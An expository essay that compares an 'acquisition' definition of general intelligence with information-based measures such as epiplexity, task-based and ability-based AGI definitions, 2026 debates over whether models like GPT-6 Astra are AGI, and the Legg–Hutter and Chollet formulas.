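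Measuring what is new by how much information it adds has absurd consequences for mathematics. If a theorem has a proof in some formal system, a short program can find one by checking every possible proof, starting with the shortest. To someone who already has the theorem's statement, that proof adds no more information than the program contains, and the same program works for every theorem in the system. A proof that took mathematicians three centuries to find may therefore add no more than one that a student finds in an afternoon.

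Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Short programs can express both the rules and the learning method, but the trained network fills megabytes and plays better than any person. According to the inequality, it learned almost nothing. Adding randomness would not solve the problem, because coin tosses add as much information as anything can but no ability. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited time to compute. Such an observer could work out everything in AlphaZero's network from the rules of chess, but no real observer has unlimited time.

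### Counting the work

A better measure has to count computation. The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. A short program can print a proof by searching through all possible proofs, but if the limit is too tight for that search to finish, any program that prints the proof in time may have to contain part of it already. How much a proof adds then depends on how much computation the reader could have done without it.

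In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of computational work called logical depth, which is roughly the time that a string's shortest programs take to print it. A million coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just copies them out, and a million repetitions of "01" are shallow too. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from that description. The proof of a hard theorem may be an example.

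Finzi and colleagues' own measure, "epiplexity", separates the patterns that a learner with limited time can find from whatever looks random to it. Suppose that a program *P* has to predict some data *X* and can run for at most a time *T*. Among all such programs, choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to write down the data exactly, given the program's predictions. A longer program is worth having only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than the bits it adds. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the extra bits needed with that program are the data's time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and high entropy, while repetitions of "01" have very little of either.

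With this measure, a deterministic process can create something. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has *k* bits and the string has *n*, the string contains only about *k* bits of information in the ordinary sense, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly *n* bits of entropy for an observer with limited time. Time-bounded complexity does not reflect this difference, because the generator is itself a short, fast program. But the generator creates only apparent randomness, so there is nothing to learn from its output.

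Other simple programs also create patterns that a learner can use. Finzi and colleagues studied rows of 64 black or white cells, in which a rule changes each cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly because the pattern is simple. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, and whoever wrote down rule 54 did not thereby supply the regularities that the models found in its results.

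A learner may even need an ability that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the name when the detective reveals the murderer, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. Crime writers can presumably solve one another's mysteries, so this example does not show an ability that people lack. In a clearer example from the paper's experiments, a short program produced sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers showed a model each sequence with part of its table missing. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program had never needed to do. So the fact that a language model learned from human text does not prove that it copied each of its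 abilities from the writers.

Epiplexity alone can't show whether an ability was transferred. It is defined for a set of data and a time limit, and it measures the structure in the data that the best program could use within that limit. A particular learner may find much less. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure may not help with a given task. But their results rebut the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, because they show that other systems can supply everything an ability follows from without supplying the ability.

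### Finding the factors of 8051

Factoring 8051 shows the difference between having the premises and having the result. Its factors are the primes 83 and 97. The number fully determines them, so they add almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense. But someone who looks for them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will fail 22 times before she reaches 83. If she has time for only ten divisions, she will not find them. Checking that 83 × 97 is 8051 takes only one multiplication.

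A friend who tells her to try 83 saves her 22 divisions. If the number were instead the product of two 300-digit primes, naming one of them would save her more than 10<sup>296</sup> failed divisions by smaller primes. In both cases the friend tells her something that was already implicit in the number, but the second hint is much more valuable because it replaces far more work.

So far she has gained only an answer. An ability would be a method for a whole class of numbers, and one such method works well when a number's two factors are close together. The first square above 8051 is 8100, or 90². The difference is 49, which is 7². Since *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), we get 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Someone who noticed this method after factoring dozens of numbers the slow way would have acquired an ability, even though the method follows from algebra she learned at school.

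### A test for transfer

The example suggests a way to quantify the graded reading. If a learner needs an amount of work *W* to gain an ability without the source and *V* to gain it with the source, then the source reduces the work by a fraction of 1 − *V*/*W*. The friend who suggests 83 reduces 23 divisions to one, a reduction of about 96%. A friend who says only that no prime below 40 will work reduces the 23 divisions to 11, a reduction of about 52%.

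A source can save a learner work without transferring an ability. A pencil, for example, saves work in long division but can't divide. To isolate transfer, we have to imagine replacing the source with one that is as similar as possible but lacks the ability, and then ask how much more work the learner would have needed.

- Beth's street map would have been just as useful if the person who drew it had been hopeless at planning routes. Her skill at planning them is therefore her own.
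- A reader who can tell good poems from bad ones, but can't write any, could give a model the same rewards as a poet with the same taste. A model that learned to write from those rewards may have taken over the reader's taste, but not the ability to write.
- The student that learned to read digits from random noise took the ability over from its teacher. If the teacher had never learned to read, its settings would have been identical to the student's. The student would have matched its ghost outputs from the start and learned nothing.

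The third case is encouraging, because the test detects a transfer that nobody could see in the training data.

The result depends on how much time and experience the learner is allowed. With no limit, it could try every possible program and so gain any ability a program can have, while with very little it could gain none. The fairest limit is usually the amount the learner actually used. Within that limit, an ability is wholly transferred if the learner could not have gained it from the replacement source, and wholly the learner's own if the replacement would have made no difference. Most abilities will fall in between.

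The test also gives a sensible result for abilities that follow from what everyone already knew. If nobody had the ability before, there is no source to replace, so the learner can't have taken it over whole. The learner may still have got parts of it from other people. The woman who found a quick way to factor 8051 learned the formula for the difference of two squares from her teachers but worked out for herself how to use it here.

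The test can be very expensive. If two textbooks teach the same method, replacing only one makes no difference, so the tester has to replace every source of the ability at once. For a language model, that could mean finding thousands of documents and training the model again without them. The tester would also have to decide how similar each replacement should be to the original, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

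### Adding to a way of thinking or changing it

The share of work that a system did for itself does not show how much the result changed the system. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes four ways in which something new can relate to the mind that acquires it, and illustrates them with changes in a language:

- Endosystemic novelty fits in alongside what is already there, as a new word does.
- Diasystemic novelty shifts many existing elements together, as a change in grammar does.
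- Parasystemic novelty forms a fairly separate part with its own close connections, like the jargon of a science.
- Ectosystemic novelty stays on the outside with hardly any connection to the rest, like a foreign language that speakers have only just encountered.

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, draw similar distinctions based on an observer's model of a system. A change is a "variation" if the model already allows for it, as when a finch's beak grows longer. It is an "innovation" if the observer has to alter the model, for instance by adding a new species, and an "emergence" if even the kinds of thing the model can contain have to change. On this view, a change is novel only relative to a particular model, since an observer whose model already included the new species would not have had to alter it.

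The trick for factoring 8051 is endosystemic for anyone who knows some algebra. The Python function in "Connecting the Dots" is also endosystemic, because it combines familiar operations. The switch from writing equations in sentences to writing them in symbols was diasystemic, because it changed how mathematicians did almost everything in algebra.

The acquisition definition can't require a diasystemic change every time, because most new ideas people have are endosystemic. But it does require abilities of many unrelated kinds, and a system that only adds to one way of thinking will run out of new kinds. Someone who knows only whole numbers can keep finding tricks with them all her life and still be unable to say what half of seven is. Discovering fractions herself or learning them from a teacher would change how she thinks about all of arithmetic, but only the discovery would count towards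 her general intelligence.

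## How does it compare with defining intelligence by tasks or by abilities?

A girl who discovers fractions and a classmate who learns them from a teacher can get the same marks in an arithmetic test. The two would also count as equal under most definitions of AGI, which describe what a system can do but not how it came to do it. Some list tasks, usually work that employers pay people to do. Others list mental abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as memory and reasoning.

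### Definitions based on tasks

The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a vaguer phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

Economists could check the charter's condition by comparing what machines and people produce, but the result would also depend on prices. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the economic value of work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a machine outperforms people at work that makes up 60% of the economy's value, and does it almost for free, the price of that work will fall, and the jobs that people still do better may soon make up most of the economy's value. In that case, the machine would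 no longer count as AGI, because its success had lowered the value of the work it does.

The charter also does not require the ability to learn. A machine would qualify even if people had taught it every job it could do and it could never learn another.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed scheme, "Levels of AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their explanations of its two scales, performance (how a system compares with people at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks at which it reaches a chosen standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the standards. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. By these standards,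 AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso, and the AI systems of about 2024 were general but only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts a grid from Morris and colleagues in which a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Morris and colleagues considered such tasks a prerequisite for generality, which brings their scheme closer to the acquisition definition than the charter is. But they set no condition on where a new skill comes from, so a system that learned every skill by watching someone else would meet their criteria.

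*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a test based on performance would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks, and that no system with finite resources could do well at all of them. It recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. Sampling partly answers the objection, since a driving examiner can judge a driver without trying every road. But a sample is a good guide only to tasks that resemble it. When an entirely new kind of work appears, an employer can infer little from a record of success at the old kinds unless it also contains evidence about learning.

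### Definitions based on abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now draw on. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tended to rise and fall together. It groups dozens of narrow abilities into a few broad ones, with general intelligence at the top.

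Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10% and described tasks for testing them. An AI that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
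| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit alone can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
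| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are well behind those of late 2026, but GPT-5's scores illustrate a difficulty with using human tests on machines. A person with full marks in mathematics must have been able to learn and remember a great deal, because nobody is born knowing algebra. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new information. It learned mathematics in training, after which its parameters no longer changed. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore evidence that a person can learn, but for a model it is evidence only that it could learn during training.

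With equal weights, an AI could score 90% without being able to keep anything it learned. An AI would lose the same ten points for being slow at reading, sums and moving a mouse pointer. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the ten scores in other ways, so that strengths make up less for weaknesses. One way is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

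Hendrycks and colleagues test parts of what the acquisition definition requires. One of their reasoning tasks requires a system to infer an unstated classification rule from feedback on its attempts, but it need not remember the rule afterwards. One of their memory tasks requires a system to learn a procedure and carry it out later when it hears the procedure's name, but the tester supplies the procedure. No task on their list requires a system to work out a method for itself and still be able to use it a week later.

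Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, the generation of speech and actions, knowledge of one's own thinking, and "executive functions" such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the people a system outperforms on each faculty.

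Burnell and colleagues define learning as gaining knowledge, skills or understanding "through experience, study, or instruction", so being taught something counts as much as discovering it. They deliberately leave out how a system does what it does. Yet they want the test questions kept secret, because success means little if a system has already seen the solutions or the strategies for finding them. They apply this concern about transfer to individual questions, whereas the acquisition definition applies it to whole abilities. They also report that good tests of learning are scarce.

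Neither list settles how even a system's abilities must be for it to count as general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend a version of a measure that the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. The measure separates how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. Arrange tasks by their difficulty *h*, for instance by the resources that a solution takes, and let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that the system solves. The system's capability is the area under this curve,

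Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*,

and its spread is

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²).

Its generality is 1/*S*, so a smaller spread means greater generality.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, the integral in the second formula is 12.5, and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, which makes its generality infinite. Another system solves half the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it has mastered half the subjects and knows nothing about the rest. Its capability is also 5, but the integral is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is only 1/5. The two systems would get the same mark on an exam with equally many questions at each difficulty.

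A system that solved all of the easiest tasks and no others would have infinite generality, so generality alone can't define general intelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives real examples of generality and capability varying separately. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together.

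### Four imaginary systems

The definitions often agree about familiar cases, since a healthy, educated adult has wide abilities and can also acquire new ones. They disagree about systems that have only some of these qualities.

- The office model does most office work better than the staff it replaces, but it learns nothing that lasts.
- The beginner knows almost nothing, but it can work out how to deal with whatever it meets, and it remembers what it has worked out.
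- The champion taught itself to play board games better than anyone and can teach itself any new one, but it can't learn anything else.
- The pupil quickly learns any ability that a teacher or a book can give it and uses it well, but it never gains an ability that its sources lacked.

| System | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Acquisition definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
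| Office model | Yes, if office work is most of the valuable work | No, because it can't learn new skills | No, 90% at most | No |
| Beginner | Not yet | Not yet | No, about 70% at most | Yes |
| Champion | No | No, superhuman but narrow | No | Yes, unless the definition requires breadth |
| Pupil | Yes, once someone has taught it the work | Yes, after enough lessons | Yes, after enough lessons | No |

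The verdicts on the office model differ because the charter is about the work a system can do today, while the acquisition definition is about what it could learn to do next. If the tax rules change, the office model may fill in the new form correctly when somebody adds the rules to its instructions, but it will need the same instructions again the next morning. A firm might not mind, because adding a page of instructions is easy, but it would mind more if nobody had yet worked out how to apply the new rules.

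The beginner would lose nearly all of the 30% for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics because it lacks education, even if it has the capacity to learn. So would an adult who had never been to school, however quickly she could learn. Burnell and colleagues compare AI with people who have a secondary education because real situations often call for abilities that schooling develops. That is sensible for judging how useful a system is now. But if the beginner could become an accountant in a month without a teacher, it would be odd to say it became generally intelligent only at the end of the month.

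The pupil is a harder case because it could get full marks for on-the-spot reasoning. Its teachers could have taught it general ways of solving puzzles and finding rules, which it then applies to fresh cases. Most people would call such a pupil brilliant. A supporter of the acquisition definition could reply that if everyone had been like the pupil, nobody would have discovered fractions, so nobody could have taught them. That shows that the pupil lacks something important, but not that it lacks general intelligence. Of all the verdicts, the "no" in the pupil's row fits least well with how people ordinarily use the term.

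### Why the definition needs a breadth clause

The champion is a clearer counterexample to the acquisition definition. It meets every condition but could not learn a task as simple as boiling an egg. Every other definition in the table excludes it.

The abilities have to differ in kind. Requiring a large number of them would not help, because people can invent any number of board games and the champion would master them all. With this breadth clause, the definition of general intelligence becomes the capacity to acquire new functional capabilities *of many unrelated kinds* that were not transferred from other systems.

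It is not obvious when two abilities are of unrelated kinds. Abilities that differ in subject matter can still be related, because a game about farming and a game about war may present a learner with the same problem. We also can't call two abilities unrelated whenever having one makes the other no easier to learn. Knowing chess doesn't help a program learn Go if it learns every game from scratch, but that doesn't make the program any broader.

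A better approach is to look at the conditions under which a system has to learn. Board games usually have exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can easily practise them millions of times. Someone learning to calm a frightened child has no exact rules, no score, and no way to repeat the same situation. A system that learns only when it has a clear score and unlimited practice is narrow, even if it can learn twenty subjects that way.

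Ability lists don't cover where abilities come from, but they are useful here because they show a tester which areas to include. For each of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues name, a tester could check whether a system can gain an ability that nobody taught it. The champion might pass for planning and problem solving, but it would fail for social cognition.

A supporter still has to decide how wide a range of abilities the breadth clause requires. If it required every kind, nothing would satisfy it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and people can't learn everything. Few people, for example, could learn to navigate by echoes as well as a bat does.

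Hernández-Orallo's measure suggests a more reasonable requirement. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of new abilities of difficulty *h* that a system can gain for itself, rather than the share of tasks it can already do. A general learner gains nearly all abilities up to some difficulty, whatever their kind, and few or none beyond it. The champion gains some very difficult abilities but fails to gain easy ones in any other field, so its spread is large. The clause would also need a minimum capability, or it would admit a system that could gain only trivial abilities.

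This requires a common scale of difficulty, which nobody has. Some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, so a scale based on human effort would make many machines look uneven. A scale based on the resources a solution takes would be fairer, but harder to draw up. The breadth clause therefore rules out the champion easily, but reasonable people could disagree about a wide range of other systems.

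### The claims of 2026

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four researchers whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in the journal *Nature* early in 2026 that general intelligence had already arrived in language models. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they began from an informal definition of it as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used:

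- Turing-test level, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level, which includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields.
- Superhuman level, which includes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They held that the best models had reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third. They thought it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.

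That is a good argument if the question is whether models can do what people do. But either the office model or the pupil could reach expert level, so the evidence doesn't settle whether models have general intelligence under the acquisition definition. The commentary's reply to critics who complain that models need far more data than children do shows the same difference between the definitions. Chen and colleagues wrote that a chess master who needed ten years to become one is just as good a player as one who needed a single year. They are right about chess, but the master who needed a year would probably learn another game faster.

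The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in a comment on Daily Nous, that a look-up table like the one in Ned Block's imaginary machine would also satisfy the commentary's definition. He added that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. His point about evidence seems right, and it is a reason to find out what a model learned from. Maudlin also said that he would not count a system as intelligent on the basis of its output alone, however good. That is much harder to accept if the output includes a long record of gaining abilities that no source had, since a fixed table could not produce such a record.

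Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the commentary changed what AGI means. They said the term originally stood for flexibility and adaptation to the unfamiliar, not success at known tasks. They cited a 1964 experiment to show that a good result can conceal a limited method. Pigeons in the experiment learned to pick out photographs containing people, and could do so even with photographs they had never seen, but this did not mean they could reason flexibly about anything else.

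The history is less one-sided than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that could acquire general knowledge and could also be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition already combined learning with usefulness. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin described AGI as able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. This is closer to the acquisition definition, although it does not exclude learning from a teacher.

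The argument intensified when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*), and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", his second such announcement that year (TechSpot, 2026). He had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

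Neither of them specified a definition, but Brockman came close in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that the important question was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stored what it learned in its settings or in written notes. The acquisition definition also allows either form of storage, as long as the notes count as part of the system. But learning a user's methods from the user is transfer, which the pupil would do extremely well.

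Another of Brockman's remarks is better evidence for his claim. During the year, OpenAI's staff had carefully written instructions showing its models the right way to do various jobs at the company. Brockman said that a number of these instructions now made Astra's work worse, because it could find better approaches than the written ones. If so, Astra did not get those approaches from the instructions, though it may have got them from other people's work in its training data. Brockman also did not say whether Astra would remember them from one job to the next.

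AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that no test is generally accepted and that the evidence is uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also did well at a set of unfamiliar games, although the games' makers warned against treating this as proof of AGI. The percentages do not measure evenness, because the tests have no common scale of difficulty. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He gave no examples, but Hernández-Orallo's measure would penalise such failures.

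The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. A company can have several systems that are intelligent in different ways without any of them being general.

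Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also referred to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would accept it as strong evidence of generality if a machine completed at least eight. Marcus had earlier co-written both the complaint that task performance is not enough and the definition based on ten abilities. These positions are compatible, since success at varied and difficult tasks can be evidence of general intelligence without defining it. But a reader could easily get three different ideas of what Astra would have to do.

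More test results may not settle such disputes. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on ability profiles and on skill at learning, and there was too little evidence about whether AI was replacing workers to judge it under an economic definition. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, so a newer model might meet more of the definitions. But the definitions measure different things, and a higher score on one need not mean a higher score on another.

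### What each definition is good for

A government that wants to know how many clerks will lose their jobs next year should look at tasks, because a program can replace clerks however it acquired its skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues recommend trials on real work for predicting economic effects. Tests of unfamiliar puzzles would be a poor substitute for these trials. Dhar and colleagues found that models that scored higher on two sets of ARC-AGI visual puzzles were not reliably better at practical tasks or more popular with users.

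Ability profiles are more useful to the people who build the systems. If a program keeps making mistakes in long projects, a trial on real work will show that it fails but may not show why. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage pointed to a particular fault that its developers could try to fix, and Burnell and colleagues suggest using cognitive tests in this way. Customers can also use a profile to see whether a system with an impressive total score has a serious gap.

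The acquisition definition is most useful for predicting what a system will do when no existing method works. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic programs with equally good results. One took all its methods from doctors, while the other worked out many of its own, in several branches of medicine. For diseases that doctors already understand, the hospital can choose the cheaper program. If a new disease appears and no doctor knows how to recognise it, the second program is more likely to diagnose it.

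## How does it compare with measuring learning efficiency?

The acquisition definition sets no condition on how fast a system learns or how much data it uses. If a new disease appears, a hospital will want a program that can learn to recognise it from ten patients. A program that needs ten thousand would be much less useful, but it could still count as generally intelligent under this definition. Other researchers define intelligence by how well or how quickly a system learns, and some have written formulas for it.

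### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they model an agent and an environment taking turns, where the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

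The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>.

- *π* is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- *μ* is an environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
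- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in *E*. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts eight times as much as one that takes 13. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they consider it intelligent to expect simple patterns. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

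The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude agent that just records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can earn some reward in almost any environment. The formula therefore accounts for breadth without the extra clause that the acquisition definition needed. It also favours quick learners, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and usually misses rewards until it finds out.

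But the formula does not depend on where the agent's abilities came from. If a designer works out the best policy for each of the thousand simplest environments and builds all of them into an agent, the agent gets full credit for the designer's work. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They say they would not care if a high-scoring agent were only a gigantic look-up table, because it could still solve a huge range of problems.

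An agent could also copy abilities during the test, if an environment contained a teacher who showed it what to do. But describing a teacher takes extra bits, so the simple environments that dominate the sum will mostly not contain one. The imaginary pupil that can learn anything from a teacher but never discovers anything would therefore probably get a low score. The formula agrees with the acquisition definition here, but only as a side effect of the weights.

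### How developers can buy skill

The designer who builds in a thousand policies illustrates a problem that Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted to solve in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like without making it any more intelligent.

Developers can use priors, or built-in knowledge, to give a system a skill without making it intelligent. An engineer might work out how to solve a puzzle from an IQ test and write the solution as a program. The program would solve the puzzle, but only the engineer would have shown any intelligence. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

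More data can also make a program more skilled. Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with a good response to each. When it meets a new situation, it gives the response stored with the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But it would be no better at dealing with situations unlike those it had stored, because more data does not improve how it judges similarity.

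To avoid crediting a system with skill that its developer supplied, Chollet looks for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. He points out that this amounts to treating the developer as part of the system. The exclusion clause of the acquisition definition has much the same purpose, since under it a machine gets no credit for methods that its developer worked out. The clause also covers every other source, including strangers whose methods reached the machine in its training data.

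### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and measures it by comparing what a system achieves with the information it had to go on. For a single task, the heart of the formula is

*G* / (*P* + *E*),

where *G* is the generalization difficulty of the task, *P* stands for the system's priors and *E* for its experience. All three are fractions of the same thing, the shortest program that can do the task well enough to pass a final test. Call that program *S*, and write *K*(*S*|*B*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *S* when it has *B* to work from.

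**Priors.** If *B* is the system as it was before training, then

*P* = (*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S*|*B*)) / *K*(*S*).

This is the share of the solution that the system starts with. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly affects it.

**Generalization difficulty.** If *R* is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, then

*G* = *K*(*S*|*R*, *B*) / *K*(*S*).

This is the share of the solution that is missing from both the training program and the original system. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that they explain, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.)

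His example is a program that has to label points on a line. In training it is given two points, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is to label positive numbers "true" and all others "false". This rule fails the test, where the point is −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is nearer to 0.15. Difficulty is high when the simplest way to succeed in training is a poor guide to succeeding on the test.

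**Experience.** Training consists of steps. If *B<sub>t</sub>* is the system at step *t* and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the information it receives then,

*E* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*K*(*S*|*B<sub>t</sub>*) − *K*(*S*|*B<sub>t</sub>*, *D<sub>t</sub>*)) / *K*(*S*).

Each step adds the task-relevant information that the system has not yet taken in. Repeating a lesson therefore adds to a slow learner's total every time, but not to a quick learner's.

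The full formula combines the results for many tasks:

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [ *ωθ* Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) · *G* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here *T* is a task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value the tester places on solving it. *C* is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. Only successful courses count, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower. "Avg" is the average over all the tasks in a range the tester chooses. For human-like intelligence, Chollet would choose tasks that matter to people.

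### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. A quick learner starts with 10 of those bits, so its priors are 0.1. It gets another 40 from its training exercises and the last 50 from things it observes during training but does not need for the exercises, so its experience is 0.9. The shortest program for the exercises would leave out the last 50 bits, so the difficulty is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

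A slow learner goes through the same training but takes in only 30 of the 90 bits each time, so it has to repeat the course twice. The first round contains 90 bits that it lacks, the second 60 and the third 30, for a total of 180. Its experience is 1.8, and its score falls to 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.8), or about 0.26.

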